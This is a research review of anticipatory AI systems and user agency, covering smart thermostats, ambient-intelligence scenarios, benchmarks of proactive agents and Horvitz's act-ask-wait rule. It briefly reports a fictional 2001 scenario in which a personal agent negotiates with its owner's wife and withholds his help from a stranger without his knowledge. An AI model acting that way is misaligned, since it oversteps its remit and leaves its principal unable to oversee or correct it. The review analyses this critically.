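# Anticipatory AI Assistants and User Choice: Evidence from Smart Homes, Assisted Living and Proactive Agents

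## What anticipatory systems are and where they came from

An anticipatory system predicts what a person will want or need and acts, or offers to act, before the person asks. Examples include a heating system that warms a house shortly before its owner comes home and an AI assistant that spots a clash in someone's calendar and proposes a new time for the meeting. Researchers have built such systems since the 1990s, and for most of that time they have also argued about how the systems affect the choices of the people who live with them.

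*PreHeat* (Scott, Brush and colleagues, 2011) describes a predictive heating controller that the team installed in five family houses, three in Seattle and two in Cambridge, England. In the American houses, radio tags on the adults' keys recorded when someone was home; in the British ones, motion sensors recorded this room by room. The software divided each day into 15-minute slots and marked each as occupied (1) or empty (0). To forecast the evening, it compared the day so far with the same hours of earlier days (weekdays with weekdays, weekends with weekends) and picked the five days with the fewest differing slots. The probability that someone would be home at six was the share of those five days on which someone had been home at six. If that was three of the five, the probability was 0.6, above the 0.5 threshold, so the controller would plan for a warm house at six. It looked up to three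 hours ahead and used the speed at which the house warmed to decide when to start heating. A house at 20°C that gains 3°C an hour needs forty minutes to reach 22°C, so the heating would start at 5:20.

Nobody asked for heat at 5:20. The controller acted on an inferred need, which is an unstated want or need that a system concludes from a person's behaviour or context. The inference was narrow because the household had chosen the temperature and the software only guessed when people would be home. But people at home did not always want heat. One man in Cambridge twice turned the temperature down because the sun was out. An action like his, which undoes or replaces what the system chose, is called an override.

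The boundary of the category is less settled. A programmable thermostat falls outside it because it follows a schedule that someone entered. Zargham, Ferguson and colleagues (2026) complain in *Proactive Systems in HCI and AI* that researchers and companies call simple reminders and recommendations "proactive", as well as systems that anticipate a person's goals and act on them. The distinction matters because a finding that people like reminders is weak evidence that they would like a system that acts.

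### Calm computing and its critics

The idea of surroundings that adjust themselves to people owes most to Mark Weiser, a computer scientist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center who coined the term "ubiquitous computing" in 1988. The idea is now often called ambient computing, meaning computing built into rooms and everyday objects that senses what people do and responds without a deliberate command. In *The Computer for the 21st Century* (1991), Weiser argued that the most profound technologies are the ones people stop noticing. He compared computers to electric motors. A factory once ran all its machines from a single engine through shafts and pulleys, but a typical car in 1991 contained 22 motors that its driver had no reason to think about. He expected rooms to contain hundreds of computers, just as unnoticed. Dourish's *Seeking a Foundation for Context-Aware Computing* traces the vision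 to this observation about attention and to a second one, that computing was becoming small and cheap enough to put into ordinary objects.

Weiser illustrated life among these machines with an invented character, Sal, who wakes to the smell of coffee. A few minutes earlier, her alarm clock had detected her restless rolling and asked "Coffee?", and she had mumbled yes. When she reaches her office building, the machines at her desk start to log her in but don't finish until she enters the room. The scenario is more cautious than its reputation suggests, because the clock asks Sal first. Weiser's concern was privacy, and he warned that networked sensors in every room could make "totalitarianism up to now seem like sheerest anarchy".

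Other researchers wanted people to be less directly involved in running computers. In 2000 the computer scientist David Tennenhouse wrote that "human-in-the-loop computing has its limits" and asked how to prepare for thousands of embedded processors per person. He proposed human-supervised computing, in which people oversee the machines instead of operating them. Want, Pering and Tennenhouse (2003) made anticipation one of seven principles of proactive systems, but still preferred human supervision to complete automation.

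Europe had meanwhile adopted a related vision called "ambient intelligence", which came out of workshops at the electronics company Philips in 1998. An advisory group to the European Commission took it up as a guide for research funding. *Scenarios for Ambient Intelligence in 2010* (Ducatel, Bogdanowicz and colleagues, 2001), compiled for that group, contains four stories about surroundings that recognise individual people and respond to them unobtrusively, often invisibly.

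One of the stories comes close to the AI assistants of 2026. Dimitrios, a 32-year-old office worker, wears a "Digital Me" that learns from his interactions and answers calls in a copy of his voice. He programmed part of it at the start, meant to update it, and never did. While he drinks coffee with his boss, it talks to his wife and tries to negotiate a delay, then decides her call is urgent enough to interrupt him. It also picks up a message from the device of an older man nearby who has left home without his medicine, a drug Dimitrios also takes. His Digital Me sends the man's device a list of pharmacies and a possible contact with a self-help group, but withholds Dimitrios's identity and does not offer his help, on the grounds that he is unavailable. Nothing in the story suggests that Dimitrios ever learns of this exchange.

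The experts behind the scenarios saw a danger that such technologies could come to involve "them controlling us", and they asked for an off-switch within reach. An off-switch would have done little for Dimitrios, because he did not know there was anything to switch off. A later EU-funded group worked through "dark" scenarios of the same world. According to *The potential dangers of ambient intelligence*, a European Commission news item on CORDIS, the group identified privacy, identity, security, trust and the digital divide as five areas of concern, but did not list choice separately.

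Rogers (2006), in *Moving on from Weiser's Vision of Calm Computing*, thought that the preoccupation with privacy had drawn attention away from other human concerns. She raises a technical objection and an ethical objection to Weiser, one of which is more convincing today than the other.

The technical objection is that people vary too much in what they do, when and why. Field studies of daily life, from people with Alzheimer's disease to busy professionals, had found routines far more fluid than the theories behind the sensors assumed. Rogers pointed to IBM's BlueEyes project, which aimed to build computers that could read a person's physical and emotional state. Its advertised achievements included a television that turned itself on when someone looked at it. Such a television could also turn on when someone reading a book looked up and stared into space. Erickson's *Some Problems with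 the Notion of Context-Aware Computing* similarly describes a car that locks itself when the driver gets out to buy a newspaper, because it has detected a closed door and a running engine. Rogers concluded that such systems would probably succeed only in highly constrained settings.

Her ethical objection applies even if the systems work. She asked whether people would want to hand their daily planning and decisions to computers, and whether their abilities to learn, remember and think for themselves would suffer if they did. She compared Sal to the Victorian aristocracy, whose lives ran smoothly thanks to servants they did not see. She wanted computing to be engaging rather than calm, with a shift "from proactive computing to proactive people". One of her examples was the Ambient Wood, where children explored a woodland with handmade devices that played the sounds of biological processes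 and showed images of organisms, giving them more to investigate for themselves.

PreHeat, five years later, fits the technical objection because it succeeded at a very constrained task. That objection has weakened now that AI assistants built on language models handle far messier requests than Rogers had in mind. The ethical objection gets stronger as the systems improve, because people get less practice at planning when a machine plans their week well. Rogers raised this as a question and had no measurements of anyone's abilities declining. Her alternative also involves more steering than the slogan implies. She recommended devices that would deliver a constant, gentle "nagging" to help people exercise more or give up bad habits. She defended this on the grounds that people would own the data and be pursuing a change they wanted, which is a reasonable distinction but depends on who picked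 the goal.

By the 21st anniversary of Weiser's article, Abowd argued in *What next, Ubicomp?* that ubiquitous computing no longer made sense as a niche research topic because its agenda had spread across most of computing. It had reached smart homes and ambient assisted living, the use of sensors and software in the home meant to help older or disabled people live independently. Care institutions used the same kinds of sensor, and Rogers had been uneasy about a residential home where researchers weighed people in their beds to track gains and losses. The readings could also reveal who was sleeping badly and, from a sudden jump in weight, that a second person had got into the bed.

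Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa then let people talk to a machine at home, but they mostly waited for a command. A proactive assistant starts the conversation or acts without being asked. The personal agents of 2026, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, also keep running between conversations and can act through the user's accounts.

### Three levels of interactivity

These systems differ in how much they leave to the user. Louise Barkhuus and Anind Dey proposed a scale for this in 2003, for an experiment with mobile phone services. *User experience of automation on context-aware applications* (Nova, 2007) quotes their definitions. With personalisation, the user specifies in advance how the application should behave in a given situation. With passive context-awareness, the application shows updated information about the situation and the user decides what to change. With active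 context-awareness, the application changes its own behaviour based on what it senses.

In a heating system, personalisation means the owner types in a timetable. A passive system might send a message to the owner's phone that the house is empty and at 16°C, and let the owner decide what to do. An active system, such as PreHeat, controls the heating itself. Sal's day includes all three levels. She programmed the light by her door to blink when there is fresh coffee (personalisation), her car's "foreview mirror" shows a traffic jam and she picks the exit (passive), and her office begins the log-in unprompted (active).

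The scale has no level for offers, such as the alarm clock that asks "Coffee?", which do more than inform but less than act. Such offers are a large part of what proactive assistants do. A product can also be at two levels at once, as PreHeat was when the household set the temperature and the software chose the hours. And an active system need not predict anything; a light that comes on when someone walks in only reacts. In the heating trial, Scott and colleagues found that the controller was already heating the space in 45% of the cases where someone returned to it after more than an hour. A purely reactive system would have left those people in the cold for a while.

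### Four meanings of lost choice

In this report, agency means a person's ability to form their own aims, choose among real options and have their choice take effect. People who say that anticipatory systems take away choice can mean at least four things, and a system may do one of them without the others.

They may mean that there are fewer options. In the Dimitrios story, Dimitrios's device sent a list of pharmacies to the older man's device but left out an offer of help from Dimitrios, who was nearby and took the same medicine. Whatever the older man's device then told him, he could not choose that help.

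They may mean that the system makes the choice. PreHeat left the household's options unchanged, since anyone could override it from a unit on the wall. But it changed the default, the outcome that takes effect if the person does nothing, by basing it on a forecast. Many people would see that as one less chore, but it looks different when the choice concerns a phone call from one's wife.

Reduced choice can also mean a weaker ability to choose, which is Rogers's worry. A person who has stopped planning may have every option and full authority over the system, and still do badly when it fails. Technology can also support the ability to choose. Rogers describes Cook's Collage, a kitchen display for people with memory loss that replays pictures of the cooking steps already taken, so that a cook who loses track after an interruption can carry on.

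Finally, a person's preferences may shift, meaning that what they want changes, as distinct from what they do or put up with. Suppose a family used to keep their coats on for the first half hour after coming home, without minding. If after several winters of coming home to a warm house they find a cool hallway intolerable, their preferences have shifted. If they would happily go back to coats but can't be bothered to change the settings, only their behaviour has changed. The heating records would be the same in both cases. It is unclear whether the family has lost anything in the first case, since tastes change for many reasons, and much depends on whether they would endorse the change on reflection.

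Felt control, the amount of control a person reports having, is a separate matter. It can stay high while options disappear without the person noticing, and it can fall even when a system does exactly what the person would have done.

### What different studies can show

We can answer some questions, such as whether a product lets its owner override it or which options it hides, by inspecting the product rather than studying people. The rest depend on five main kinds of evidence.

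Interviews can reveal people's reasons, such as why someone finds a helpful sensor humiliating, which log files don't record. They are a poor way to establish how often something happens or what causes it. They are especially poor at detecting preference shifts, because someone whose wants have drifted may remember having always wanted the same thing. Diaries record small events sooner after they happen, including irritations that people would forget by the time of an interview. But people can only write down what they notice, so Dimitrios's diary would not have mentioned the man without his medicine.

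Deployment studies put a working system into everyday use and record what happens. Scott and colleagues alternated daily between PreHeat and a fixed timetable for an average of 61 days per house. In the two British homes, PreHeat used 18% and 8% less gas and cut the time people spent in underheated rooms by 38% and 60%. In the American homes, gas use stayed about the same, but time in underheated rooms fell by 84% to 92%. Occupants overrode the system to get heat 23 times, 21 of them on timetable days. The two overrides on PreHeat days happened because a guest had no radio tag and a resident had left hers in the car. The study is strong evidence about gas use and warmth in five houses, but it offers almost no evidence about how it feels to live with such a system. The houses belonged to the researchers and their colleagues, so the team deliberately collected no subjective ratings.

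In studies of simulated assistants, researchers script the assistant's behaviour, have a hidden person play its part, or ask people to react to a described situation. This lets them vary one thing at a time, such as when the assistant interrupts, and test actions that would be risky in real use. But participants have little at stake. Someone who lets a simulated agent spend pretend money for half an hour may behave quite differently after three months with a real bank account. Simulated houses can also be unrealistic. Scott and colleagues doubted that software models of heating were accurate enough to detect savings of less than 10%.

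Randomised trials use chance to decide who gets a system, or when, so a difference in outcomes larger than luck would produce can be attributed to the system. They provide the best evidence on cause if the design suits the question. Alternating conditions by day, as in PreHeat, worked well for measuring gas consumption, and average outdoor temperatures under the two conditions were within 0.3°C of each other. This design would be useless for detecting a preference shift, because the same family experiences both conditions and carries its new tastes from one day into the next. Researchers would instead have to randomise whole households and follow them for a long time. To detect a weakened ability to choose, they would also have to remove the system and see how people manage.

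The available measures also limit what trials can show. Zargham and colleagues point out that researchers validated the standard questionnaires on usability and user experience only for systems that wait for a command. Those questionnaires often miss whether an unrequested action came at a suitable time and whether the person had consented to it.

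## How a system infers needs from behaviour, and what it misreads

PreHeat let households choose the temperature. The Nest Learning Thermostat, which went on sale in the United States in October 2011, tried to learn their preferred temperatures too. It was the first mass-market thermostat there to use machine learning. It cost $249, when an ordinary programmable thermostat cost $30 to $40, and its selling point was that owners did not have to program a heating and cooling schedule.

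### From dial turns to a schedule

The original Nest thermostat's Auto-Schedule feature learned from the temperatures people chose. Whenever someone changed the temperature, on the wall unit or from a phone, the thermostat stored the new setting with its time and day. After about a week it turned these records into a weekly schedule, which might hold 70°F from seven on weekday mornings and 62°F from eleven at night. It followed that schedule and revised it as people made further changes. If a motion sensor in the wall unit detected no movement nearby for about two hours, a second feature, Auto-Away, treated the house as empty and switched to an "away" temperature. Owners could edit the schedule by hand or turn either feature off.

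Turning a thermostat's dial shows that someone wanted a different temperature at that moment. A schedule built from that change also assumes that they will want the same temperature at the same hour on other days. In *Making Sustainability Sustainable* (Yang, Newman and Forlizzi, 2014), an owner in Texas said he had set 75°F at 4:30 on a Wednesday and later found the same setting on Monday, Tuesday, Thursday and Friday.

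Dial turns become weaker evidence of what people want once the schedule starts to act, because people then turn the dial in reaction to the schedule. Someone who comes home to a house at 62°F may turn the dial to 72°F to warm it quickly, though 68°F would have suited them all along. Nest's engineers knew about this problem. *Enhanced Auto-Schedule* (2014), a Nest Labs white paper on a redesigned algorithm, describes testing the algorithm on past data from thermostats whose owners had switched schedule learning off soon after installation, because those owners' dial turns were a better guide to what they wanted.

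The white paper also describes the company's trials before the launch. One version of the thermostat saved energy by turning the temperature down to a number the owner had never set, and people were unhappy with it. Another version started from a ready-made schedule, which people resisted so strongly that they used more energy than they would have with a blank one. Nest Labs concluded that Auto-Schedule should start empty and should never choose a temperature the customer had not selected. The company gives no figures for these trials, but its rule is sensible. It limits what the software can get wrong, because every temperature in the schedule is one that somebody once chose, though perhaps not for that day.

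### A visiting daughter and an "arrogant" thermostat

Yang and Newman (2013), in *Learning from a Learning Thermostat*, interviewed 23 people in 19 American households that had bought a Nest. Ten of the households also kept a diary for three weeks, noting when they came and went, what they changed and how they felt about the thermostat. The sample is strongly biased. The researchers sought the person in charge of the thermostat in each household, and 18 of those 19 people were men. They were mostly technically skilled, fairly affluent and keen on new gadgets. The researchers tried to find more women who had initiated the purchase, but had little success. Owners like these probably check what a device has learned more often than most people would, so the study is more useful for identifying kinds of misreading than for estimating how common they are.

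One Nest owner, a software designer in California, said in February 2012 that the thermostat seemed to understand how warm he liked his house. By August he was thinking of uninstalling it. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had come to stay, and the family turned the temperature down for her. The thermostat made the cooler setting part of the daily routine. "I can't train it to make different assumptions," he complained. The data correctly showed that the family wanted the house cooler at those hours, but not why, or that the daughter would leave.

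In California a temporary setting had lasted too long, but a participant in Michigan had the opposite complaint. This person would set 75°F in the evening, expecting it to hold for the night, and called the Nest "arrogant" for changing it back. Making the algorithm more or less responsive to the dial would have helped one household and made things worse for the other. The thermostat had no information about how long each person meant a setting to last, because a dial can't record that.

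The motion sensor also made errors. A man in Arizona was working at home when he noticed that the house had warmed to about 80°F, because the thermostat had failed to detect him and started Auto-Away. He set it back to 73°F, switched Auto-Away off, and then walked past the thermostat every hour for six hours so that it would detect him. A week later he found that the air conditioning had run all day in an empty house. He regretted switching the feature off but still didn't trust it enough to turn it back on. In four of the ten diary households, Auto-Away failed at least once to start when everyone was out. An owner in Texas first suspected that he had spoiled the feature by telling it too often that he was still at home. Months later he decided that the thermostat was in the wrong place to detect people.

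Some owners responded by controlling what the thermostat could learn. A software developer in Minnesota spent his first week adjusting the temperature constantly, because it was fun, and got a schedule that was "all over the map". He erased it and started again, limiting himself to three changes a day. A professor in Colorado wrote his schedule by hand because he did not want the Nest to learn from his family, who he thought set the temperature needlessly high or low. This put his preferences ahead of theirs. The learning method depends on people using the dial naturally, which both owners had stopped doing.

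Most participants still liked the Nest overall, chiefly for its design and phone control. Yang and Newman write that more than half found it remembered their settings "well enough". This was a narrow majority, as they name nine people in this group and eight for whom the learning did not work well. Many of the satisfied participants kept regular hours or steady temperatures, which left the thermostat less to infer, and they were willing to correct the schedule by hand.

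### Why fewer corrections need not mean a better fit

Nest Labs redesigned its thermostat algorithm in 2014 to take more account of each adjustment. The new version also treated a lack of adjustments as a sign of satisfaction, known as "silence as approval". In a six-week field trial in late summer, the company told all participants that they were getting a new version but gave half of them the old one. People with the new algorithm adjusted the temperature 8% less often than the others (an average of 30.74 times against 33.31) and edited the schedule 31% less often (1.16 times against 1.69).

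The 8% amounts to about one fewer adjustment every 16 days. Nest Labs doesn't report the number of participants or a margin of error, so it is hard to tell how much of the difference was due to chance. Giving half the participants a placebo was a good idea, though. In a later survey, 36% of the people who had received the old algorithm said they preferred the "new" one, compared with 46% of those who really had it.

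The company took the drop in corrections to mean that the new schedules fitted people better. This may be right, because in simulations the new algorithm chose longer energy-saving periods, which should have led to more corrections if they were badly timed. But people also leave a bad setting alone because they haven't noticed it. Yang and colleagues describe a woman with a manual thermostat who normally turned it up from 64°F to 70°F when she got home. Once she forgot, and realised only after her husband had come home two days in a row and remarked on the cold. In a log of her dial turns, she would have appeared content with 64°F.

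The same researchers went back to nine of the Nest households 12 to 21 months after installation. Most of the people they interviewed now touched the thermostat only to change the temperature directly, and many had not looked at the schedule for six months or more. In four of the nine households, the owners discovered during the interview that their Nest was not doing what they believed. The man in Arizona found that his "away" setting was 80°F, while his normal setting for an empty house on weekdays was 85°F, so the air conditioning cooled the house more when he went away for the weekend than when he went to the office. A woman in California said the thermostat knew what temperature the couple liked at various times of day, but her husband then checked and found that one of their two Nests had no schedule.

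Corrections reveal only the failures that people notice. The Nest owners in the study were mostly comfortable, but all of them had also hoped to save energy, and people don't feel wasted energy the way they feel a cold room. Few manual adjustments would be a fair sign of success only if comfort were all they wanted. In the company's trial, both groups had the same six weeks to lose interest, so fading novelty should not explain the difference between them. But the difference could still have come partly from an algorithm whose mistakes were harder to notice.

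### Would more sensors have helped?

Yang and Newman argued that more data and better models would still leave a gap between what a system can sense and what people intend, an idea they took from Lucy Suchman's work on human-machine interaction. Some behaviour is unpredictable, some preferences change, and some events are too rare to form a pattern. They did not blame their findings on one badly designed product, though they granted that the first Nest learned its schedules from dial turns alone and that its makers could easily have added sensors for guests, humidity or sunshine.

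This is convincing about intentions, but a system can avoid many mistakes without knowing them. A guest sensor would have shown that the house in California held an extra person that week, though not why the family wanted cooler air. An algorithm designed to be cautious could then have excluded that week's data from its learning. The sensor would have been less useful on the daughter's next visit, when she might no longer have been pregnant and the weather might have been cold.

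*Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (Shaikh, Teutschbein and colleagues, 2026) came close to testing a system that can watch nearly everything. The study used 1,800 hours of phone screenshots from 20 people over four weeks, and an AI model described what each person was doing, about one action every 15 seconds. The study trained a separate predictor for each person on the first two weeks and tested it on the fourth. The predictor saw the last 16 actions, searched its notes on the person's earlier behaviour, and predicted the next eight actions, or about two minutes of phone use. Another AI model scored each prediction from 0 to 1 for similarity to what the person then did. A score of 0.5 meant the prediction was broadly right but wrong in some details.

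Only 17.1% of predictions reached 0.5. In the 10% of cases where the predictor was most confident, 26% did. These results are not an upper limit, because the predictor was a small model by current standards and had only two weeks of data per person. The task was also much harder than PreHeat's, which was to choose between "home" and "out".

Even perfect predictions would leave the gap that Yang and Newman had in mind. In one of Shaikh and colleagues' examples, a person has snoozed the alarm at 7:00, 7:01 and 7:02. The obvious prediction is another snooze, but the record is equally consistent with the person needing more sleep and with their needing someone to get them out of bed.

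### Needs that someone has written down

Language models can use evidence that the Nest lacked, such as email. Suppose the father in California had emailed his daughter to say that they would keep the house cool until she left on Sunday. An assistant with access to his email could have found both the reason for the setting and its end date. Yang and Newman's argument still holds for sensed behaviour, where they wanted people to flag exceptional settings themselves. Access to email would remove much of that work, because the father would have written the message anyway, but he would have to let the assistant read his mail.

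Current models are good at finding needs in written records. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated company with consistent emails, chats, calendars and files, in which 120 tasks were hidden for 44 employees. Without instructions about any particular task, an AI agent had to read an employee's records, work out what that person still had to do, and do it. The strongest models found 92% to 99% of the tasks, while the weakest of the 17 tested found half.

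The agents' mistakes resemble those in the Nest study. Over all the test runs, the agents listed 1,663 tasks that the employee did not have. In 60% of these cases, they had reopened a request that someone had already answered, much as the Nest kept cooling a house for a guest's sake. In another 28%, they had picked up a request addressed to a colleague, much as a thermostat might learn one person's preferred temperature from another person's adjustments. The records contained the correct answer each time, so more data would not have helped. Better models avoided some of these mistakes. Claude Opus 5.5 never took a colleague's request, though it still reopened about 12 finished requests per run.

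The test is also easier for the models because every task began with a written request. An employee's inbox shows what other people want from her. She may have decided not to act on one of those requests, and the benchmark would count an agent that respected her decision as having missed a task.

### Needs that nobody has stated

Accuracy falls when the system has to work from behaviour again. For *ProAgentBench*, Tang, Tang and colleagues (2026) recorded more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students, and marked the moments when people turned to an AI for help. They then had models predict from the preceding five minutes of activity whether the person was about to want help and, if so, what kind. About half of the test moments were real requests, so guessing would have scored about 50%. The best model they prompted reached 64.4%, and the best score for naming the kind of help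 was about 38%. Several models predicted a request almost every time, so they caught nearly all the real requests but also raised false alarms at nearly all the other moments.

The models in that test date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well do better. A small open model's timing score rose from 57% to 74% after training on 741 real examples, compared with 62% after training on the same number of AI-generated ones. Even with the real examples, it identified the kind of help needed only 42% of the time. The benchmark also treats opening a chatbot as needing help, although a student might open one out of habit, or need help but prefer to keep trying alone.

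Other tests support this. In *Sensing What Surveys Miss* (2026), a system that judged when study participants needed help was right 61% of the time in its best condition. In *PASK* (2026), models given a fragment of a user's situation and a short profile scored from 18.8 to 83.3 out of 100 at spotting an unstated need. Many of these models were good at either offering help or staying silent, but few were good at both.

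Researchers have also put language models in charge of simulated homes, where the models have much the same difficulty as the Nest did. In *SimuHome* (2025), models handled explicit commands to devices fairly well but did considerably worse when they had to infer what the person wanted, such as from a remark that the room feels stuffy. *OmniSmartHome* (2026) found the same weakness with implied requests. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), which tested 13 models on 1,100 household tasks, the models handled direct control well but were unreliable when a request was ambiguous or depended on remembering a person's preferences, both of which apply when a visiting daughter dislikes the heat.

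All of these tests score a guess against an answer fixed in advance. Pei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HALO*, instead asked people whether the help was acceptable. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models to invented situations in which nobody had asked for anything and doing nothing could be the right response. They accepted 72.88% of the best model's responses. Of all the responses they rejected, 61% came too early or went too far. Reading more seemed to help. Annotators accepted 59% of the reminders that models sent after opening the relevant files or database records, against 41% of those sent without opening them. The gap shrank to about nine points when models were compared at the same moment in the same story, so much of the original gap came from which models did the reading and in which situations.

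The annotators were judging on behalf of imaginary people, and Pei and colleagues acknowledge that the same offer can be useful to one person and intrusive to another. In *After Talking with 1,000 Personas*, Xuan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to account for that variation by training an assistant on the simulated weeks of 1,000 invented people. The training was meant to give it a reasonable starting guess about things like timing and how much initiative to take, which it would then adapt to each real user's feedback. The 34 people who tried it reported more satisfaction, trust and comfort as it adapted. They were responding to prepared scenarios, so the result is stronger evidence that they liked the assistant's manner than that it could read their needs at home.

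### What happens when the system asks

An assistant that is unsure what someone wants can ask them, which the Nest could not do. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how being asked affects people. In the study, 180 people made everyday decisions with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock that they could install within a week. The assistant first asked half of them two questions about their preferences, such as whether they wanted to install the lock themselves. The researchers planted a mistake in two of every three of the assistant's answers. These answers matched the preferences people had just expressed but broke one of the stated requirements. For example, a lock might suit someone who wanted to install it themselves but arrive too late.

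People who answered the assistant's questions felt better understood, and they asked for a different option on grounds of taste in 11% of cases, compared with 19% in the group that had answered no questions. The questions had evidently picked up real preferences. But these people also spent less time reading the answer (55 seconds on average, against 81) and accepted more answers unchanged (60% against 46%). They accepted 52% of the wrong answers, against 39% in the other group, and were most likely to accept a wrong answer when the mistake concerned the part of the decision that the assistant had asked about.

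The experiment cannot separate the effect of answering a question from the effect of getting a more personal reply, because real assistants deliver the two together. Whatever the cause, people accepted more wrong answers, and a company that judged the assistant by how often people corrected it would have counted this as an improvement.

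## How a system decides whether to act, ask or wait

A system that predicts what someone needs can act, ask or wait. Eric Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, proposed a way to choose among these in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). He tried it in LookOut, an add-on for the email program Outlook. When someone opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that they would want to check their calendar or arrange a meeting because of it. LookOut did nothing if the probability was low, and if it was high, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment for the person to correct or save. In between, it asked whether they wanted help, in one version through an animated character that accepted answers such as "sure" and "go away".

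Whether a system should act depends on the consequences of a wrong guess as well as the probability that the user wants the action. A 70% chance that someone wants to see their calendar may be enough to open it, because they can easily close it. A 70% chance that they want to accept an invitation is a poor reason to accept it for them, because another person will already have received the acceptance.

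### Acting or staying out

Horvitz's rule comes from decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty. Leave asking aside for a moment. The person either has the goal or doesn't, and the system either acts or stays out, which makes four possible outcomes. Each gets a utility, a number for how good that outcome is for the user. The expected utility of an option is the average of its two possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are. If p is the probability that the person has the goal, then:

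- acting is worth p × (correct action) + (1 − p) × (wrong action)
- staying out is worth p × (missed help) + (1 − p) × (rightly staying out)

The system should choose the option with the higher expected value. Suppose that when the user wants help, acting scores 1 and staying out scores 0, and that when the user doesn't, acting scores −1 and staying out scores 1. (Horvitz puts utilities on a scale from 0 to 1, but only the relative sizes of the gaps between them affect the decision.) If p is the probability that the user wants help, the expected value of acting is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, and that of staying out is 1 − p. The two are equal when p is two-thirds, so the system should act when p is above about 0.67.

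The same algebra gives a threshold for any four utilities. Let H be the harm of intruding, which is the utility of rightly staying out minus the utility of acting wrongly. Let B be the benefit of helping, which is the utility of a correct action minus the utility of missed help. The system should act only if its probability of being right is at least H ÷ (H + B). In the example, H is 2 and B is 1, so the threshold is 2/3, which means the system must be at least twice as likely to be right as wrong.

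The threshold for acting depends on the situation. Horvitz points out that an unwanted window is worse for someone concentrating on another task, so the system should be more certain before opening one. A bigger screen lowers the threshold because the window is less of a nuisance. Being in a hurry also lowers it, because a rushed person loses more when help doesn't appear.

### Asking as a third option

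The system can also ask the person first. Horvitz expects asking to be worth less than doing what the person wanted, but more than doing something they didn't want. Suppose asking scores 0.8 whether or not the person wants the action, which is 0.2 below the best outcome because answering takes some effort.

| | Person has the goal | Person does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | −1 |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.8 |
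| Stay silent | 0 | 1 |

Asking is worth 0.8 whatever the probability p. Silence is worth 1 − p, which is more than 0.8 only when p is below 0.2. Acting is worth 2p − 1, which is more than 0.8 only when p is above 0.9. The system should therefore stay silent below 0.2, ask from 0.2 to 0.9 and act above 0.9.

This makes the system more cautious, since it no longer acts between 0.67 and 0.9. It also now asks the user a question between 0.2 and 0.67, where it used to do nothing. In the lower half of that range, the user will usually answer no.

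If a wrong action has a much lower value, say −9, acting is worth 10p − 9 and becomes better than asking only when p reaches 0.98. The lower threshold stays at 0.2 because it depends only on the values of asking and silence. A system that might send an embarrassing message should therefore ask in almost every case where it would otherwise act, but it has no more reason than before to ask about unlikely guesses.

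The value of asking matters just as much. If a badly timed question scores only 0.5, the range of probabilities in which asking is best shrinks to between 0.5 and 0.75 in the original example. If the question scores below a third, asking is never the best choice. But when a wrong action scores −9, a question that scores 0.5 is worth asking between 0.5 and 0.95, so even an irritating question can be worthwhile if it prevents a serious mistake.

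Horvitz also tried to make mistakes less harmful. When LookOut could not determine which day a message referred to, it opened a view of the whole week instead of guessing. If a wrong action scored 0.5 instead of −1, the system in the example could act at a probability of 0.6 or higher, rather than 0.9. If someone ignored LookOut's question, the character waited, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared.

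Even a correct offer of help can come too early. Horvitz's team recorded how long several users spent on a message before they called up the scheduling tools on their own. This time increased with message length, then levelled off. LookOut used this pattern to delay its offers for a few seconds while people read.

### Whose utilities, and whose probabilities

The calculation's reliability depends on the utilities it uses. LookOut's designers chose default utilities, but users could replace them or directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting. This gives users considerable control, but only if they use these options, and many of the Nest owners in Yang and colleagues' follow-up had not looked at their heating schedule for six months.

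Research on cars suggests that one set of numbers for everyone will fit most people badly. *Towards Informed Autonomy Design* (Zepf, Stampf and colleagues, 2026) reports how much initiative 126 people, nearly all living in Germany, thought a car's assistant should take with each of 14 functions. The scale was 0 (the driver does everything), 1 (the assistant suggests), 2 (it acts after approval), 3 (it acts unless the driver objects) and 4 (it simply acts). Eleven of the 14 functions averaged between 1 and 2. The average was highest for weather updates (2.77) and lowest for starting a film (0.53). People were more willing to let the assistant overtake another vehicle (1.48) than send a text message (1.15). Functions that people thought risky for their safety, privacy or standing with others tended to get lower ratings.

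People disagreed widely around those averages. Differences between functions accounted for only 20% of the variation in answers, and differences in how much automation people liked in general accounted for another 20%. The other 60% was a mixture of noise and individual tastes, such as wanting the car to choose the music but never the temperature. The survey cannot separate the two because each person rated each function only once, without any particular situation in mind. Even so, a designer who sets one threshold per function accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Zepf and colleagues also trained software to predict preferences for functions that were not in its training data, using ratings of their risk, urgency and other characteristics. It ranked the functions reasonably well by how much initiative people would accept on average, but predicted individual preferences poorly.

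The rule also needs calibrated probabilities, which means that when a system gives a probability of 0.9, it is right nine times in ten. LookOut's training shows how calibration can fail. Horvitz trained its text classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of which concerned scheduling. If only one message in ten concerned scheduling in a user's real inbox, and the designers didn't correct for the difference, the classifier would give a probability of 0.9 to a group of messages of which only half concerned scheduling. LookOut would then keep opening the calendar when it should ask. It continued to learn from its user's own mail, which could fix some of this over time.

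Errors in the probabilities matter most when mistakes are serious. If a wrong action scores −9, a system that reports a 0.99 probability of being right will act. If it is actually right nine times in ten, acting is worth 0 on average, while asking would have been worth 0.8. Detecting this kind of error takes many cases. Over 50 decisions, a system that is right 98% of the time should make about one mistake, and one that is right 90% of the time about five. An assistant that books one flight a month for someone would need just over four years to reach 50 decisions. Data from other customers would provide enough cases sooner, but would only show how reliable the assistant is for travellers in general.

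### What people think of being asked

Horvitz's rule predicts that people will want a confident system to act and an unsure one to ask. Chiang, Chou and colleagues (2020) found roughly that in *Exploring the Design Space of User-System Communication for Smart-home Routine Assistants*. Twenty people in Taiwan, aged 20 to 33, acted out domestic scenes, such as waking up and wanting the light on, in a laboratory furnished as a living room. A hidden researcher simulated a system that switched appliances on too early, too late or by mistake. The system sometimes announced its confidence level in messages like "I have 20% confidence that you want to turn on the AC".

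Most participants wanted the system to act without asking when its confidence was high and to ask permission when its confidence was low. Some found it redundant to be asked when confidence was high. Participants were less tolerant of actions taken without any notification, which a few found frightening.

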